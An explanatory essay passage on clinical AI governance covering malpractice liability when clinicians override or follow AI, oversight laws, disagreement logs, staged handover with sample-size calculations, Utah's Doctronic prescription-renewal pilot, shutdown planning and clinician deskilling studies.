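Patients also seem to prefer the more cautious opinion. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a scan had found a small lump in their lung. In one version, the AI put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and recommended another scan at once, while the radiologist put it at 1–2% and recommended waiting six months. In that version, 47.9% chose to wait, compared with 63% when the same radiologist worked without AI. They also rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 instead of 7.5.

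This doesn't mean they trusted the AI more. In another version, where the radiologist gave the higher estimate and the AI the lower one, 64.5% chose the immediate scan, compared with 52.1% when the AI gave the higher estimate. Given the same two estimates, people were more worried when the higher one came from the radiologist. They had no information about which was more accurate, so wanting the scan was reasonable either way. But a radiologist who often calls for less testing than the AI may lose patients' confidence even if she is usually right.

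A hospital can strengthen these pressures with its own rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a hospital in Shenzhen where a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If both the clinician and the AI were wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. This gives an unsure clinician a reason to follow the AI, since she may then share liability for a mistake instead of bearing it alone.

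The rule also makes her liability depend on the outcome, which she couldn't know at the time. If she is right in nine of every ten overrides, she is still liable for harm in the tenth. A fairer test would be whether the override was reasonable given what she knew.

### What the experiments can't show about real courts

Mock jurors read a short description, while real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case. An expert who explained why the radiologist dismissed the flag might change many minds. The experiments also begin with a lawsuit over a harmed patient, so they don't measure how often missed diagnoses lead to lawsuits.

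Most malpractice cases settle out of court. Jurors' attitudes could still affect these settlements, because lawyers may offer or demand more money if they expect a jury to punish an override. But nobody can estimate the size of that effect from the mock verdicts, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents.

### Whether rejecting better advice is negligent

A doctor can be wrong without being negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) analyses negligence under English law. A patient who sues must show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Under the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an outdated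 practice merely by showing that many colleagues follow it.

There is a good argument that the law will eventually require doctors to use machines that outperform them. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would do so in some areas of diagnosis once a machine was demonstrably superior. English courts could reach the same result under *Bolitho*, since a judge could find it illogical to ignore a cheap and more accurate test. Berz cites a case in which a court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests, because the risk was small but the possible harm was serious. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that doctors may face liability for ignoring AI once it becomes part of the standard of care.

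Berz argues that better average performance isn't enough. An AI system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do badly on patients from groups that were rare in its training data. The doctor also has to be able to justify her decision, which is difficult if she can't tell why the software reached its answer.

The hospital evidence supports the first of these points. Northwell's radiologists were usually right when they disputed the AI's flags, while the clinicians in the ear study were usually wrong when they rejected their AI's answers. A court should therefore ask how often an AI is right in disagreements of the same kind, rather than how accurate it is overall.

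According to Berz, English doctors have no general duty to follow AI today. Such a duty could arise if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its recommendation. The doctor could still depart from the advice, but would need a reason, such as something about the patient or a known limitation of the software.

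It is sensible to require endorsement, because individual doctors can't test the software themselves. Requiring an explanation is harder to defend, since explanations added little to the neurosurgeons' accuracy in the study described earlier. If a tool proved right in 90% of disputed cases, the lack of an explanation would be a poor reason to ignore it.

Following the AI can be negligent too. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests after a tool fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if NICE had endorsed it. Even then, it might not be if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour, or if the manufacturer's instructions warned against using the tool for such patients.

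### Who else could be liable

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whose article Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

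Giving the doctor the final say can also protect the company that made the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital should check what responsibility its contract assigns to its staff, especially if they have no time to review each result.

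In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended harms a patient. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes the association's October 2026 framework, which splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses.

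The AMA represents physicians, so naturally it wants others to pay. Still, its argument is strong when a doctor has to use a system whose inputs she can't check. The system might, for example, recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results.

Such a law would give doctors even more reason to defer to the AI if it protected them when they followed it but left them liable whenever they overrode it. It should protect reasonable decisions to follow or override the AI. It also shouldn't leave patients without compensation, which is one reason to require developers to carry insurance.

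### Rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify when those staff should override the system.

Hospitals have some time to prepare, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

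The US has no equivalent general rule. The FDA decides which software it regulates as a medical device, including image readers such as the clot detector. Software that comments on a patient's record can be exempt if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The January 2026 guidance described earlier kept that condition. These rules don't require a doctor to follow the software or protect her if she doesn't.

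Some states reserve particular decisions for people. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, an insurer can deny care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another qualified professional makes the decision. Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Texas allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records the AI creates.

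Even under laws like these, the algorithm's output can determine the decision in practice, as the NaviHealth example suggests. None of the three laws gives nurses a general right to override a hospital's alerts, so a nurse who doubts a sepsis warning depends largely on her hospital's policy and ordinary professional standards.

### Whether a disagreement log can be used in court

A hospital should assume that its records of disagreements between doctors and the AI can be obtained in a lawsuit. In the US, a patient who sues can usually get her medical record and often the electronic log of who opened what and when. Some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the scan, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Later reviews of whether the doctor was right may have more protection, because many states keep peer review confidential and a federal law protects certain material prepared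 for patient safety organisations. The protection varies and generally doesn't cover the original facts. Hospitals should therefore store reviewers' verdicts separately from the patient's record and get local legal advice before they start.

A court may hold missing AI records against a hospital if the law required the hospital to keep them. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which the court judged a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements. In another case, *Shawe-Lincoln*, a call log was missing, but the court refused to draw the same kind of inference because nobody had a duty to keep it.

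The AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months. That is too short for many disputes. Some of the cancers that arbitrators dismissed in the London breast screening study appeared only at the next screening, about three years later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence by then. It would be safer to keep the logs for as long as the medical record.

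A log can help the doctor as well as the patient. If it shows that she saw the flag, looked again and gave a specific reason for rejecting it, she can use it to show that she took the warning seriously. Logs from many cases also provide an error rate, which is the kind of evidence that made mock jurors more lenient. If a patient sued a Northwell radiologist over a missed clot, the radiologist could tell the jury that when radiologists there disputed the AI's flags, the AI was wrong about six times in seven.

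## When to give the AI more authority, or less

A log of reviewed disagreements may show that a hospital's rule for settling them is out of date, because the AI system or the clinicians have become better or worse. Changing the rule in stages limits how many patients a bad decision can harm. A cautious plan might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | Who approves it | What sends the AI back a stage |
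|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software stores answers that clinicians don't see | Good results elsewhere and a working log | Head of department | Crashes, or far more flags than expected (switch it off) |
| Advice | In silent running, the AI caught clinicians' errors without too many false alarms | Head of department and the hospital's AI committee | Clinicians accept too many wrong answers |
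| Advice that takes a reason to override | The AI is right in well over half of disagreements of that type | AI committee | Reviewers find that most overrides were right |
| The AI decides, and a clinician can appeal | No serious errors in about 3,000 cases of that type | Medical director and hospital board, after legal advice | A serious error, or a rise in successful appeals |
| The AI decides alone | The same again during the appeal stage, with patients doing at least as well | Hospital board, plus a regulator where the law requires one | A serious error, an untested update, or too few staff to take over |

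A committee should decide whether to move the AI up a stage, but a senior clinician on duty should be able to move it down at once. The company that sells the software can supply evidence but shouldn't have a vote.

Some decisions should never reach the fourth stage. Dr. Parker's choice of dose, for example, depends on what her patient fears, so no accuracy data would justify taking it away from the two of them.

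### How many cases are enough

Suppose the AI is truly right in 67% of disagreements, as it was against junior residents in the Singapore mammogram study. The hospital wants to show that this is better than an even split. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of disagreements it has to review is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.67 × 0.33)) / (0.67 − 0.5)]² ≈ 65.

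If the AI and the expert disagree in 5% of cases, it takes 1,300 cases to collect 65 disagreements. The AI passes if it is right in at least 41 of those 65.

In the same study, the AI was right in only 55% of its disagreements with consultants. The committee would need about 780 disagreements, or nearly 16,000 cases, to show that 55% is better than an even split. It should also decide in advance how many times it will test the results. If it tests them ten times as they come in and stops at the first statistically significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

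These reviews don't show that the AI is safe, because they count a harmless mistake and a fatal one equally. If serious errors occur in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. So a hospital that has seen none in 3,000 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. (For other numbers of cases, dividing three by the number gives the highest plausible rate.)

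The 3,000 cases usually determine when a hospital can hand over a decision, because they take longer to collect than the 1,300 and are needed to check for the rare, serious errors that nobody will be there to stop once the AI decides alone. Even a good system may fail this test. One that averages one serious error per 3,000 cases has a 63% chance of making at least one during the test. After one error, the hospital would need about 4,750 cases in total, without a second error, to reach the same conclusion.

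Reviewers may not have to examine all 3,000 cases. Removing the clinician adds harm only where she would have decided differently from the AI. During silent running she decides without seeing the AI's answer, so reviewers can look at the 150 or so disagreements and count the serious errors the AI would have made and she avoided. But if the hospital wants to limit the AI's total rate of serious errors, including those the clinician would also have made, reviewers have to check the agreements too.

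**The hospital should split its results by type of case and group of patients.** Suppose the AI is right in 67 of 100 disagreements about chest scans, but in only 5 of the 20 that involve patients who have had lung surgery. It is right in 62 of the other 80, so the hospital should give it more authority only over patients who haven't had lung surgery. Small groups take a long time to test. If 5% of patients have had lung surgery, 3,000 cases include only 150 of them, and even if the AI makes no serious errors in those 150, its true rate of serious errors for that group could be as high as 1 in 50. The hospital could pool its data with other hospitals or leave those patients to clinicians.

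### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged handover outside hospitals. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

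The patient photographs the label of an existing prescription. The software checks it against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It can renew 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

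1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The third phase is therefore close to a system in which the AI decides and its decisions can be appealed.

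The number of patients is small for giving the AI that much authority. If each of the 1,250 patients had one renewal and reviewers found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 in 400. There are also fewer than seven patients per drug on average. The list includes vitamin D, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. A hundred safe renewals of vitamin D would reveal little about the safety of renewing flecainide. The contract names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

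Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 720 and passed the other 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and approved all but about 22. Physicians thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious.

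These results are encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had collected. If it had failed to ask about a relevant symptom, they might not have noticed. Asking a second physician only when the first has doubts can also raise the approval rate but never lower it. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit after about three months. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

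In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that the board had heard about the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the AI must prove consistently safe in each phase before the next begins, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. That is a fair answer for the first phase. The American College of Physicians objects mainly to the later phases, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

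Utah approved three more AI pilots in October 2026. They cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

In November, the state also published a draft law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, a clinician's review counts as meaningful only if she can change or reject the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does a review by someone with too many outputs or too little time. Doctronic's second and third phases would fail this test, so they could run only under a special agreement with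 the state, like the one it has now. Hospitals would also have to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. Hospitals elsewhere could usefully keep the same records without waiting for a law.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would make it much easier for AI to gain authority. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), it would give an AI provider a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if the AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the provider would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so an overworked agency could end up licensing a provider without examining any evidence. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and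 Iowa in 2026.

### New versions, patients and machines

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals were overcautious. Utah's AI office, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the company loosened the system to approve half of the 280 referred cases, without making it better at identifying which ones needed referral, about 97 of the 140 extra renewals would be cases that physicians thought the AI was right to refer. The 91% agreement rate is no evidence about these cases, because the old version never recommended renewing them.

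Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, uses the term "scope creep" for the risk that, once a tool is in use, its maker could change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. The Doctronic contract provides for regular updates but doesn't require the tool to return to an earlier phase when it is updated.

Some of the evidence about an old version is still useful when a new one replaces it. A hospital can run the new version on 3,000 stored scans for which the right answers are known. If it gives the same answer as the old version on 2,940, reviewers need to examine only the other 60. If none of those is a serious error, and the old version had made none, the new one has also passed the test. The developer must not have used these scans for training, and they should resemble scans of the hospital's current patients.

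This works less well for software that talks to patients. A new version may ask different questions, and nobody can know how past patients would have answered them. Clinicians should go back to approving each of the system's decisions until it has collected new evidence.

To do any of this, the hospital has to know the version has changed. From 28 December 2026, US rules will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals' contracts should therefore give them advance notice of updates and the right to delay them.

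The AI can also get worse without an update. New equipment can make it flag more patients, as newer X-ray machines probably did in the NHS breast screening study. A change in patients can also make its flags less reliable. If the share of scans with a lung clot fell from 10% to 5%, the share of correct flags from the detector described at the start would fall from 67% to 49%.

Reviewing outcomes would reveal such changes late, but hospitals can check daily what share of cases the AI flags. If it normally flags 10% of 200 scans a week, chance alone would produce a week with 33 or more flags less than once in five years. Such a week could reflect a new scanner, a software fault or an unusual number of sick patients, so the hospital should investigate before changing anything.

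### Switching it off

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems, including Parkview Health, increasingly plan how to turn an AI tool off before they start using it. The plan should name someone who can turn the tool off at night and explain how staff will learn that it is off. A radiologist who doesn't know the tool is off may take the absence of a flag to mean that the AI found nothing. It's often better to return the tool to silent running than to shut it down, because the hospital can then keep collecting evidence about the fault.

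Switching the AI off is easy while it only gives advice, but much harder once staff have been reassigned. If the AI reads 300 scans a day alone and a radiologist reads ten an hour, switching it off adds 30 hours of radiologist work a day. A hospital without the staff to do that work will be tempted to leave a faulty system running. Hospitals should rehearse a shutdown before the AI starts deciding alone, and keep enough staff to manage a real one.

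### Whether clinicians can still take over

Those staff also need to be good at the task. A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, suggests that clinicians who use AI may become worse at working without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

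The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so the season or the mix of patients could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Another figure is harder to explain by loss of skill alone. ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. In randomised trials, such software raised detection by about eight points. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

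A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
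| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth could have fallen by up to 24% or risen by up to 12%. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in these clinics, but a smaller one is possible. Both studies could also be right if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny growths, which the Norwegian measure wouldn't have counted.

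AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

In all three studies, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. If an AI system decided alone for years, clinicians would stop practising the task, and their skills would probably decline more. They would then catch fewer of the AI's errors, making their veto less useful. The hospital might conclude that the AI should decide everything, even though its own policy had caused the decline.

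*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. One option is to have clinicians handle a random share of cases without AI, which also keeps the comparison between clinicians and AI up to date. But this would be slow to detect a decline in skills. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 825 colonoscopies in each period, far more than one doctor does in a few months.

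For scans, it would be quicker to test clinicians each year on stored images with known answers. Some of the images should come with a wrong answer from the AI, to measure how many of its errors clinicians still catch. If their scores fall, the hospital should give them back some of the AI's cases while the AI is still working well, so that they get practice before they have to take over from it.
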